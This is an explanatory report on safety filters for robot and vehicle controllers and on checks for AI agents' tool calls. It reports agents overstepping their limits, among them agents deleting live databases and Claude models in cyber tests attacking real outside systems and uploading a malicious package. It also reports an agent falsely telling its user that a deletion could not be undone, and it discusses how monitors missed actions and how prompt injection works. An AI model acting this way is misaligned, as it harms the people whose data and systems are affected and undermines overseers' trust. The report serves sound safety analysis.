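In a simplified version of the formula that Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) give in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, a safety filter makes the smallest correction it can by choosing the command u that

minimises ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Here u_policy is the action the policy proposes, and h is a safety function that is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The rate constant α sets how fast h may fall. h may fall quickly when the machine is far from the limit, but only slowly when it is close, and not at all once h reaches zero. Control engineers call a suitable h a control barrier function.

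Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall and h is its distance d from the wall. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed v, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes

v ≤ αd.

With α at 1 per second and the robot 0.5 m from the wall, the filter allows at most 0.5 m/s. It leaves a policy's command of 0.3 m/s unchanged and reduces a command of 0.8 m/s to 0.5 m/s. If the policy keeps commanding 0.8 m/s, the distance to the wall after t seconds is 0.5e^(−t) m. The robot is 18 cm from the wall after one second and 2.5 cm after three, but it never reaches it.

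Software recomputes the command at intervals, so this smooth curve is an idealisation. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) proves that the guarantee nearly holds if the intervals are short, typically 0.01 seconds or less. The guarantee fails when the intervals are long. If the filter updated only every 1.5 seconds, the robot would continue at 0.5 m/s for 0.75 m and hit the wall.

### Standstill, chattering and no safe command

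When a pillar stands between the robot and its goal, and the policy commands 1 m/s straight at the pillar's centre, the filter slows the robot and prevents contact. But it never steers the robot around the pillar, because adding sideways motion would take the command further from the policy's proposal. The nearest permitted command is always a slower one in the same direction, so the robot creeps up to the pillar and stays there.

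A small misalignment can free the robot. If the policy's command points 5 degrees off centre, the filter removes the part directed into the pillar and leaves about 0.09 m/s along the pillar's surface. The robot slides sideways, the angle grows, and the robot gets round the pillar. At a wide flat wall, it would slide until it was directly opposite the goal and then stop.

The filter has worked as designed in this case, since it contains no information about the goal. The fix has to be made in whatever proposes the commands. Gadipudi and colleagues generated example commands for training by starting from a controller with a built-in sideways component to prevent deadlock.

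Two other failures can look similar from outside, but they have different causes.

| | What happens | Why | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standstill | the robot stops short of the obstacle and stays there | the policy keeps proposing the blocked direction | a planner that proposes a way round |
| Chattering | the robot jerks back and forth near the limit | the policy heads for the limit again after each correction | a filter that looks several steps ahead |
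| No safe command | the robot crosses the limit, or a backup takes over | no command within the machine's power meets the condition | earlier intervention, or a proven backup |

The last failure cannot occur in the wall example, which assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Suppose instead that it is moving at 2 m/s, 0.5 m from the wall, and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 1 m to stop, so the optimisation has no solution. Designers often add slack, which lets the software break the condition at a heavy penalty. The software then always produces a command, but the command is no longer guaranteed to be safe. Gadipudi and colleagues use slack for robots that need time to brake, and keep the condition strict for those that can change speed instantly.

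### Measuring chattering

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig write in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) that earlier researchers had described chattering only in words. The paper measures chattering by how sharply the executed commands change from one step to the next. Its filter predicts the machine's path some way ahead and approves a command only if a safe continuation exists.

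The usual version of such a filter minimises only the next correction. It can therefore let a drone fly almost to the limit and then push it back hard, and the controller then steers towards the limit again. The new version minimises the sum of the next M corrections, with later ones counting for less. To predict them, the filter runs the controller forward on a model of the machine. This works when the controller is a neural network, which the filter can query as often as needed, but not when it is a human pilot.

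Both versions were tested on a palm-sized drone. Its target path went 1.5 m to either side of a centre line, beyond the 0.75 m limit. The results are averages over five flights.

| | Usual filter | Ten steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Swing near the limit | 16.3 cm | 3.6 cm |
| Sharpness of command changes | 30.3 | 6.2 |
| Largest correction | 0.46 m | 0.30 m |
| Steps with a correction, out of 497 | 76 | 194 |

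The smoother filter intervened more than twice as often because it began correcting earlier and more gently. Counting interventions alone would have made it look worse. It also took about 60 percent longer to compute in simulation.

The drone used a conventional controller. Learned policies were tested only in a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, where having the filter look further ahead made command changes up to 73 percent less sharp. The usual filter chattered in that simulation even though its model of the cart was very accurate, so a better model alone would not have stopped the chattering. These measurements support Jäger and colleagues' view that filters can introduce chattering, at least for this common kind of filter.

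### Masking, replacing and projecting

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared choosing the nearest safe command with two other ways to correct a policy. Suppose commands run from −1 to 1, only those from −0.5 to 0.5 are safe, and the policy outputs 0.8.

- **Projection** picks the nearest safe command, 0.5. This is the filter described above.
- **Replacement** discards the proposal. It substitutes a random safe command or one from a backup controller.
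- **Masking** prevents the policy from choosing an unsafe command at all. In the version that Krasowski and colleagues devised for continuous commands, the software squeezes the whole range into the safe one, so 0.8 becomes 0.4.

The experiments tested each method on two simulated balancing tasks, an inverted pendulum and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and repeated each training run with ten random starting points. All the corrected policies stayed safe throughout training, but the uncorrected ones still broke the limits after they had stopped improving.

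The methods differed more clearly on the drone task, where replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least. This is surprising because replacement ignores the policy's proposed command. One reason may be that projection puts the machine exactly on the edge of the safe range, where fewer safe commands are available at the next step. A few bad proposals in a row can then leave hardly any. Small rounding errors also sometimes left the projection with no solution, so the software fell back on an earlier plan or a backup. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a team already has a suitable safety function.

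That advice may not apply far beyond balancing tasks. A random safe command does little harm to a drone that only has to hover near one point, but it could be disruptive for a car in traffic. Krasowski and colleagues call for harder tests before drawing firm conclusions.

### Learning from a command that was never executed

When a safety filter corrects a policy's command during training, the learning algorithm can attribute the result to either the proposed command or the executed one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the executed command, since otherwise the algorithm links outcomes to actions that never happened. If the policy proposed 0.8 m/s and the robot moved at 0.5 m/s, the algorithm would attribute the result to 0.5 m/s.

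The experiments support this only for some algorithms. In Krasowski and colleagues' tests, crediting the executed command helped with projection but hurt with replacement, most clearly for PPO. PPO, a widely used algorithm, assumes that its training data come from its own current choices, and training it on replacement commands violates that assumption.

Crediting the proposal also has a drawback. For the robot 0.5 m from the wall, proposals of 0.6, 1 and 5 m/s all become 0.5 m/s and earn the same reward, so training gives the policy no signal that 5 m/s is more dangerous than 0.6 m/s. Gadipudi and colleagues call this action aliasing. The filter also keeps the robot out of near-collisions, so the policy gets no training in recovering from them.

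Penalising corrections makes the rewards for the proposals differ again. If the penalty grows with the square of the correction, it is 0.01 units for proposing 0.6 m/s and about 20 for proposing 5 m/s. In Krasowski and colleagues' tests, even a fixed penalty for every intervention gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions. But a similar penalty made the agent do much worse in Thumm and colleagues' navigation task. The tasks probably explain the difference. A balancing drone scores best in the middle of its safe range, so it loses nothing by staying away from the edge, whereas a navigating robot may have to pass close to an obstacle to reach its goal.

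### What happens when the filter is removed

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) provides the clearest measurements of how much a policy relies on a safety filter. A simulated drone had 5 seconds to fly a figure of eight and scored up to 1 point at each of 250 steps for staying close to the path. The limits on its position were 5 percent tighter than the path, so following the path perfectly would break them.

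The team trained some policies without the safety filter and others with it. Those trained with the filter started every attempt from a safe state and received a penalty proportional to the square of each correction the filter made. The team trained five copies of each policy, then tested them from 100 starting points, both with and without the filter.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
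|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 for breaking a limit | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy that scored highest with the safety filter was nearly useless without it, because it had learned to send commands that worked only after the filter corrected them. Its score fell from 214, equivalent to staying about 28 cm from the path, to 31, equivalent to about 1 m. That distance is at least half the height of most of the figure.

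A penalty ten times larger removed most of this dependence and reduced the filtered score by less than 2 percent. However, the unfiltered scores at that setting varied much more, with a standard deviation of 50 points, compared with 14 with the filter. Another tenfold increase made them steadier but lowered the score to about that of a policy trained with no filter or penalty.

A good score without the filter is not evidence that a policy is safe. No policy broke the limits with the filter on, but every policy did when it was off, although larger penalties led to fewer violations.

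Training with the filter has a clearer benefit for safety during training than for final performance. When both flew with the filter, the best policy trained with it beat the best one trained without it by 2 percent, much less than the spread between runs. On a real drone, the advantage was 20 percent over a policy trained with no penalties, but 1.5 percent over one penalized for breaking limits. During training in simulation, policies without the filter broke a limit in 67 to 83 percent of steps, compared with about 0.2 percent for policies with it. The filtered policies' violations occurred because the team had softened the limits so that the filter always had a solution. For a robot that learns in the real world, the lower violation rate could determine whether it survives training.

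A policy's reliance on its safety filter can be worse when a mistake means a collision. Gadipudi and colleagues used SAC, another common algorithm, to train simulated robots with a filter, then removed the filter. The robots collided in 98 percent of episodes.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025), a simulated drifting car needed heavy correction early in training and much less later. This is encouraging, but it does not show whether the car could drive without the filter, because a policy that needs only one correction in a thousand steps might still crash without it.

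### Training a policy to do without

Some researchers use the filter to train the policy and then remove it, partly to save computing time. For 20 robots that share a space, the joint filter that Gadipudi and colleagues use takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available at each step, and it requires every robot's position and intended command. Their trained policy takes 0.6 milliseconds on each robot and uses only what that robot can sense.

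Yang and colleagues train a policy with a safety filter and a reward for satisfying the safety condition, and use neither after training. A Unitree G1 humanoid robot trained this way climbed stairs and avoided obstacles with no filter running.

Gadipudi and colleagues go further. Their policy learns only from commands that the robots actually executed. They also train it on invented emergencies, which no robot has to enter for real. The software places robots close to obstacles or to each other, computes the filter's response, and trains the policy to copy it.

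They compared their method with CBF-RL in simulation. The table covers robots that need time to brake and can sense only their immediate surroundings. Each cell covers 300 episodes run without a safety filter.

| Robots and obstacles | New method: collisions | New method: robots reaching goal | CBF-RL: collisions | CBF-RL: robots reaching goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 0% | 100% | 2.7% | 99.0% |
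| 3 and 2 | 0% | 100% | 22.7% | 99.3% |
| 3 and 4 | 0% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 11.4% |

CBF-RL was designed for single robots, so the lower rows test it outside its intended use. Collision counts also need to be read alongside how often robots reach their goals. With three robots that could change speed instantly and four obstacles, the CBF-RL policies collided in only 4.7 percent of episodes, but no robot reached its goal. A policy can evidently learn to do something like standing still and continue after the filter is removed.

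The new method had no collisions in 1,800 episodes with local sensing. If all those episodes were equally risky, the true collision rate would be below about 0.17 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That is a good result for a laboratory but far too weak for a road vehicle. The policies collided in up to 8.3 percent of episodes when they could see the whole scene, although one might have expected that to be easier. A policy trained with three robots avoided collisions in groups of up to eight, and the team flew up to five small drones together without a filter.

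The method comes with a proof that bounds the effect of small errors. For robots that can change speed instantly, if the policy never exceeds the permitted rate of approach by more than ν, then h never falls below −ν/α. In the wall example, a policy that is always up to 0.05 m/s too fast, with α at 1 per second, can end up at most 5 cm beyond the limit, however long it runs. If the designers set the limit 10 cm in front of the wall, the robot will not touch the wall. Establishing ν is difficult because training measures the policy's errors only in the situations the designers thought to sample, and the estimate of collision risk holds only if those situations cover what the robots later meet.

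### Keeping the filter for good

Other work accepts the policy's dependence on the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and used behind the same filter can, in the long run, perform as well as one trained to satisfy the safety limits. The policy needs no information about the filter. *FAITH* (2026) follows the same principle and leaves safety out of the policy's reward, so the policy learns to adapt to the filter's interventions only from their consequences.

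This division of labour is attractive because the policy no longer has to weigh speed against safety, but it makes the machine dependent on the filter. A correction can come too late, as it did in the crashes of Desai and colleagues' drone. If a planner is reasonably careful without the filter, a missed correction may pass unnoticed. If it routinely commands 5 m/s and relies on the filter to reduce that to 0.5 m/s, a missed correction may well cause a crash. Designers who plan to keep the filter on therefore still have a reason to penalise corrections, and doing so reduced performance by less than 2 percent in the figure-of-eight tests.

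A delayed filter can fail even if it misses no corrections. Suppose the robot approaches the wall at 1 m/s, α is 1 per second, and the filter's distance readings are half a second old. The filter should begin to slow the robot at 1 m, but by the time it reads 1 m, the true distance is 0.5 m. It keeps allowing too much speed, and the robot hits the wall at about 0.2 m/s. The filter could avoid this by subtracting from each reading the distance the robot may have covered since, which is 0.5 m at full speed. To do so, it would need a value for the delay, as the monitor of the cart with slow brakes did.

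Engineers need to retest a planner's performance when they change its filter, even though they do not need to verify the filter again when they change the planner. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and in operation, because the policy learns strategies that avoid needless overrides. If engineers tighten a filter after an accident, the machine should remain safe, provided the new filter is sound, but the policy may run into limits it did not meet in training. In an extreme case from the figure-of-eight tests, adding a filter to a policy trained without one cut its score from 222 to 200.

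### Filters for larger models

The proofs above require a formula for h and a model of how the machine moves, both of which are harder to obtain for complicated robots. *FAITH* and *Turning Safety into Competence* therefore learn the filter from data too, which brings back the difficulty of verifying a neural network.

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In principle, a safety filter can check these movements without knowing the reasoning behind them, but it also needs distances to people and objects. Krasowski and colleagues note that a guarantee holds only if the system measures its state within known error bounds, so the perception software needs verifying as well. If the filter takes its distances from the same images as the model, both can miss the same obstacle, such as a person's hand. These models also commonly send movements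 in chunks, so a filter has to check each movement as the arm carries it out or predict the motion over the whole chunk.

Some hazards have no obvious constraint function h. A filter can keep a cup of water 10 cm from a laptop, but only if someone thought to write that rule.

### Safe commands that add up to a failed mission

*Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents Simplex-Drive, a Simplex design for cars. A learned policy drives, and a verified switch can hand control to a backup that avoids other vehicles' predicted paths. The paper reports that Simplex-Drive always kept the car safe in simulated lane changes in dense traffic, without sacrificing performance.

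*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) reports a later experiment in which a learned controller steered a vehicle along a path. A backup controller kept the vehicle within 0.9 m of the path but lowered its average speed. In one version, the backup stayed in control for at least 12.45 seconds after each switch to it, which prevents rapid switching between the controllers but leaves the faster one unused. The two results are compatible, since the loss of performance depends on how often the backup takes over and how soon the learned controller gets control back.

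Neither experiment tested whether the vehicle was going to the right place. Suppose a car has fuel for 12 minutes and its destination is 10 minutes away. The planner proposes three one-minute detours in turn, each ending where it began. All three are free of collisions, so a safety filter approves them, but after the third the car has too little fuel to reach its destination. To prevent this, a separate check on the mission would have to reject the third detour.

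*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tests a monitor that predicts several steps ahead and rejects a planner's command if the car would become unsafe or the mission impossible. When it rejects a command, the car keeps its lane and slows down. The tests used a highway simulator, and each mission had checkpoints to pass, areas to avoid and a limited budget. The researchers corrupted the planner's commands, for example by making it skip a checkpoint or waste time.

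They compared it with an adapted version of Simplex-Drive. The table gives the share of missions that succeeded.

| Source of commands | No check | Simplex driving check | Mission check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based planner, 108 runs each | 44% | 44% | 73% |
| Learned policy, 36 runs each | 28% | 25% | 75% |

The driving check could not detect any of the mission faults because it had no information about the checkpoints, the forbidden areas or the budget. The experiment is more informative about how much a mission check can recover. The researchers had not trained the learned policy for these missions, so its low score alone is unsurprising. Results from the smaller samples are uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

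When the monitor looked one step ahead, 52 percent of missions succeeded and the fallback took over about 17 times per run. When it looked four steps ahead, 72 percent succeeded and the fallback took over about five times per run. When there was no fault, the monitor still rejected 8 percent of good commands with four steps, 11 percent with six and 2 percent with eight. These results appear to come from as few as six runs each, so the differences may be due to chance.

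The fallback activated in all 30 failed missions that Tsai and Hariri analysed, but it was not enough to prevent failure. Dense traffic contributed to 21 of them. Slowing down in the same lane can keep a car from hitting anything for a while, but it cannot take the car back to a checkpoint it has passed, and it uses time the mission may need. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the monitor needs a fallback that can replan the route. Such a fallback would have to do much of the planner's job, so it would be harder to verify than one that only slows the car.

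## Software agents that deleted data or reached real systems through their tools

An AI agent that works through software has the same basic structure as the vehicles and robots. A language model proposes each action, and software that is mostly conventional checks it and carries it out. Since July 2025, such agents have deleted companies' live data and broken into outside organisations' systems. In most of these incidents, either people relied on a limit that was written only in the model's instructions, or a credential allowed far more than the job needed.

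### From request to effect

An agent acts by making tool calls, and each call passes through five steps.

1. The model writes a request that names a tool and its settings, such as `delete_file(path="drafts/old.txt")`. The model only produces text, so nothing has happened yet.
2. The software that runs the model compares the request with its permissions. It then passes the request on, refuses it or asks a person. Amazon's coding agent Kiro, for instance, asks for authorisation before every action by default, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.
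3. The software sends the request to the service that will act on it, often with a token, a string of characters that works like a password.
4. The service checks the token and carries out the request.
5. The software returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes its next request.

A bad request can be stopped at step 2 or step 4, but each check has only part of the relevant information. The software around the model can take the user's instructions into account, but it may not be able to determine what a request will do, especially if the request goes through a general tool such as a command line. The receiving service can identify exactly what it is about to delete but not the reason, and it may accept a valid token as sufficient permission. Written instructions to the model, which take effect before step 1, can make a harmful request less likely but cannot block it.

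### Replit: a freeze that no software enforced

Replit hosts apps that people build by chatting with its AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor who runs SaaStr, was using the agent to build an app for a database of business contacts. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* recounts that after nine days of work he told the agent to freeze the code, then returned to find it had erased the database. The lost data covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream.

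Tom's Hardware quotes Lemkin calling his instruction "a code and action freeze", so he meant it to cover all the agent's actions, not just code edits. But the freeze was only a message to the model, and no software blocked deletions while it was in force. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had made changes during the freeze and wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". SaaStr argues that critical systems need controls that block unauthorised changes, whoever or whatever makes them.

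The database had no protection against this kind of mistake either. Until then, Replit's apps had used a single database for both development and live customer data, according to a Replit announcement listed by PulseAugur. Requests to change test data and live data therefore went to the same place, so a permission check could not have distinguished them by destination.

After the deletion, the agent falsely told Lemkin that there was no way to reverse it. Masad replied that Replit had backups and a one-click restore, and Lemkin got his data back. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first. A user who trusts such an answer may stop looking for a backup, or start overwriting data that is still recoverable. A list of available backups from the hosting service would have been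 much better evidence than the agent's answer.

Replit soon began to separate development data from production data. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported in July 2025 that the change was in beta, with a dedicated development database as the default. According to Replit's later documentation, apps on its current database system get a separate production database when they need one, and owners of some older apps can create one when they publish. Replit also introduced Plan Mode, which is closer to the freeze Lemkin wanted because it lets users discuss ideas with the agent without starting any changes to the code.

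Separate databases also make it safer to undo a mistake. The rollback described in Replit's guide discards every change made since the chosen checkpoint, so if an app has only one database, undoing an agent's error can erase data that customers entered after that checkpoint. But separation does not protect live data from an agent that holds a credential for both databases.

### PocketOS: one token for everything

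On 24 April 2026, a coding agent working in PocketOS's separate staging environment, used for testing, deleted the company's live database. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The date comes from the AI Incident Database, and both PocketOS's founder and its hosting company, Railway, published accounts.

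According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that held the database. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single deletion request. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for a person to notice and intervene. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's behalf that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database.

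Crane cites Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live systems, but the agent's command ran anyway. The agent had used a general program for sending web requests, so no one could tell from permission to run that program what a particular request would do. Railway's service then accepted the token as valid and deleted the volume at once.

Crane also had written rules for the agent and later asked it why it had broken them. In its reply, which Crane calls a confession, the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. That rule did not literally cover the deletion, which was made through a request to a hosting company. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. Crane's broader argument, that written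 rules are advisory and the systems receiving the requests have to enforce limits, does not depend on those details.

Crane wrote before Railway had recovered the data, and the two accounts differ on several points.

| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of the token | every token has full authority | narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious |
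| Confirmation | none | none through this route; deletions on the website had a 48-hour delay |
| Backups | stored in the same volume and lost with it | the deletion made them look unavailable; Railway also keeps separate copies offsite |

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace, project, or environment within a project. These limits only partly address Crane's complaint, because they restrict where a token works but not what it can do there. The domains presumably belonged to PocketOS's live service, so a token confined to that service might still have been able to delete its volume. Crane wants tokens limited by operation as well, which would have prevented this deletion.

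Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard, the website where they manage their services, had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Railway's programming interface deleted volumes immediately because Railway had designed it for scripts, whose authors decide in advance what to delete. An agent can send the same request based on a guess that nobody has reviewed. Volvo's City Safety had a similar gap in protection at Tempe because it worked only when a person was driving.

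Railway eventually recovered the data, but the outage still hurt PocketOS's customers. The latest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. Abdelwahab does not specify which copy Railway used in the end.

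Railway now also delays deletions made through its API by 48 hours, and it delays the deletion of backups. The delay would help even if the model, the written rules and the token all failed again, as long as somebody noticed within two days. It might not help if an agent corrupted the data instead of deleting it.

Abdelwahab also recommends a newer connection for agents, with a fixed set of tools, short-lived tokens and access only to the projects the user selects. These limits are sensible, but the claim that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" with them is too strong. An agent that can also run commands and find a powerful token on the same computer could bypass the approved connection. The agent at PocketOS bypassed Railway's existing protections this way.

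### Kiro: was it the agent or the permissions?

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about a similar incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. In *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the newspaper reported a 13-hour interruption to a customer system in mid-December 2025, after engineers let Kiro make certain changes. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

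Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not to AI. In a statement, Amazon describes a brief interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It says that no customers contacted the company about the interruption and that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It also calls the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Amazon had earlier told the Financial Times, in remarks quoted by The Decoder, that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It also told the newspaper that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

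These explanations are largely compatible, because the newspaper's sources describe how Kiro came to propose the deletion and Amazon describes why the system allowed it. In its statement, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose to delete the environment, and it does not say how long the interruption lasted.

Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have stopped the request whether it came from an agent or a person. Gizmodo replies that a person could have made the same error, but that an agent made this one. One incident is not enough to show whether agents choose drastic solutions more often than engineers do. If they do, the distinction matters, because permissions that were safe enough for an engineer might be too broad for an agent acting on the engineer's behalf.

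Kiro requests approval before acting by default, which should have given the engineer a chance to stop the deletion. Amazon did not say in its statement whether Kiro requested approval or whether somebody had changed the setting. If the engineer approved the deletion without realising what it would do, the approval step needs to show the consequences more clearly, but the problem is in the settings if Kiro did not request approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which should help in either case because a second person has to agree.

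### Anthropic's tests: a simulation connected to the internet

In Anthropic's incidents, its models had access that neither the company nor its testing partner knew about. Anthropic measures a model's hacking ability by giving it a fictional scenario and asking it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, from a target machine. The models in these tests ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

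In three cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) traces the problem to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that ran the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. In each test, something else had also not gone to plan.

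| Model | What did not go as planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | a real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | it downloaded the company's user records and deleted an account, until the system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | the public software repository it reached was the real one | it uploaded a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed, and continued until the session timed out |
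| Internal research model | the target machine shut down after 24 hours, in the middle of the test | it entered an unrelated company's system, then recognised the company as real and stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | it accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | it entered a third party's system and read one person's data, until it used up its budget |

Unlike Lemkin's freeze, which prohibited certain actions, Anthropic's false statement about internet access implied that real harm was impossible, which removed a reason for caution. Anthropic also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. A model that trusted the instructions could reasonably assume that the first unfamiliar machine it found was part of the exercise, but that assumption became harder to justify as evidence against it accumulated.

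In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly blaming the test set-up and not the models' behaviour. It relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which usually described the internet as simulated. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 9 September 2026) revises that judgement. Anthropic concludes that the models discounted evidence that they were on the real internet, which it calls biased reasoning, and that they recklessly pursued their tasks despite possible harm. It also regrets making such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. The explanations from the agents at Replit and PocketOS deserve the same caution.

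### How the models treated the evidence

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's tool calls, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79 percent of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1 percent of cases.

This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The original model had a legitimate reason to expect a simulation because Anthropic had told it there was no internet access, and the copies had not received that statement. Cybersecurity tests also often include realistic details.

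In a more convincing experiment, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to uploading the package, with added evidence that the repository was real. With the evidence, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead with the upload about 45 percent of the time either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of reruns.

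Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but usually assumed, wrongly, that the organisers had authorised the attack. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the share of reruns in which the model interacted with it from about 69 to 23 percent, and a firm message from the test's operator reduced it to zero. Telling this model which systems it had permission to access would therefore have been much more useful than telling it which ones were real.

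Timing also affected how well an instruction worked. In some reruns, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of cases when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55 percent when it had taken one turn since, and 40 percent after three turns. These figures come from one model already pursuing a harmful plan, so they do not measure how quickly an ordinary instruction loses its effect. They do show that a written limit can be unreliable in a long task, and the runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

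The internal research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it first appeared. Anthropic reran it from the point where it had recognised the real company, for up to ten more actions at a time, and it stopped in only 5.5 percent of reruns. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5 percent chance of ending the attack, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be

1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%.

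The chances may not be independent, as Anthropic notes. A model that has talked itself into continuing once could keep doing so indefinitely.

Some of the models would have stopped if they had been able to, but the original set-up gave a model with no valid target nothing to do except keep searching. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort the task when it lost its target, and tried seven more times later in the run. When Anthropic reran the internal research model with a command for ending an impossible task, the model used it in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

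The models' training may also have contributed. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, so a model may learn to assume that it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. Anthropic also omitted some exercises that teach models to accept failure from Mythos 5's training, and it now considers this a mistake. In a simulated reconstruction of the tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they had written that the environment was fake. Because it was in fact simulated, it is unclear how well the figures predict behaviour on real systems.

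The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not everything they did there. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in a separate test. The model was given internet access on purpose in that test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). METR, an independent AI evaluator, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. Until it reports, the judgement that the models were biased and reckless rests mainly on Anthropic's own analysis.

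Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. One check, which examines an agent's proposed actions before they run, would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal research model's. A monitor that reviews records afterwards flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

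## Which engineering lessons carry over to checks on an agent's tool calls

A check on tool calls, like a safety controller, can stop a learned planner's proposal before it takes effect. Five lessons from physical machines have direct counterparts in software. Designers need to set a priority rule for conflicting commands, have the checker read the system's state directly, choose a safe state in advance, explain each refusal, and keep false alarms rare enough that people leave the check on. The safe state is the hardest to transfer, because halting software halfway through a job can do more damage than letting it finish.

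### Which rule wins

The braking systems at Tempe could not run together partly because nobody had decided which had priority. When a company, a developer and a user each write rules for an agent's tool calls, someone must likewise decide whose rules have priority. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) ranks the sets of rules. Its software tests a call against the highest-ranked set first and moves on to the next only if that set neither allows nor forbids the call. A user's rule therefore cannot override what the company has forbidden or explicitly allowed, so a broad permission at the top can cancel a sensible restriction in a lower-ranked set.

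*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) allows a call only if it has at least one permission, satisfies every requirement that applies to it and breaks no prohibition. One unmet requirement or broken prohibition blocks the call however many permissions it has, so the rules don't need to be ranked. This suits software better than cars, because refusing a call usually causes only a delay, whereas a car that obeyed every request to brake would brake for every false alarm.

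### Reading the system's state

A checker that relies on the agent's account will share the agent's mistakes. Sankar and colleagues' checker takes its own snapshot of the database before each decision. In their example, an attacker uses prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the agent reads. The attacker tells the agent to bill a price difference to the attacker's gift card and claims that the customer has approved. The checker refuses because it finds no record of the customer's confirmation and the card is not on the account.

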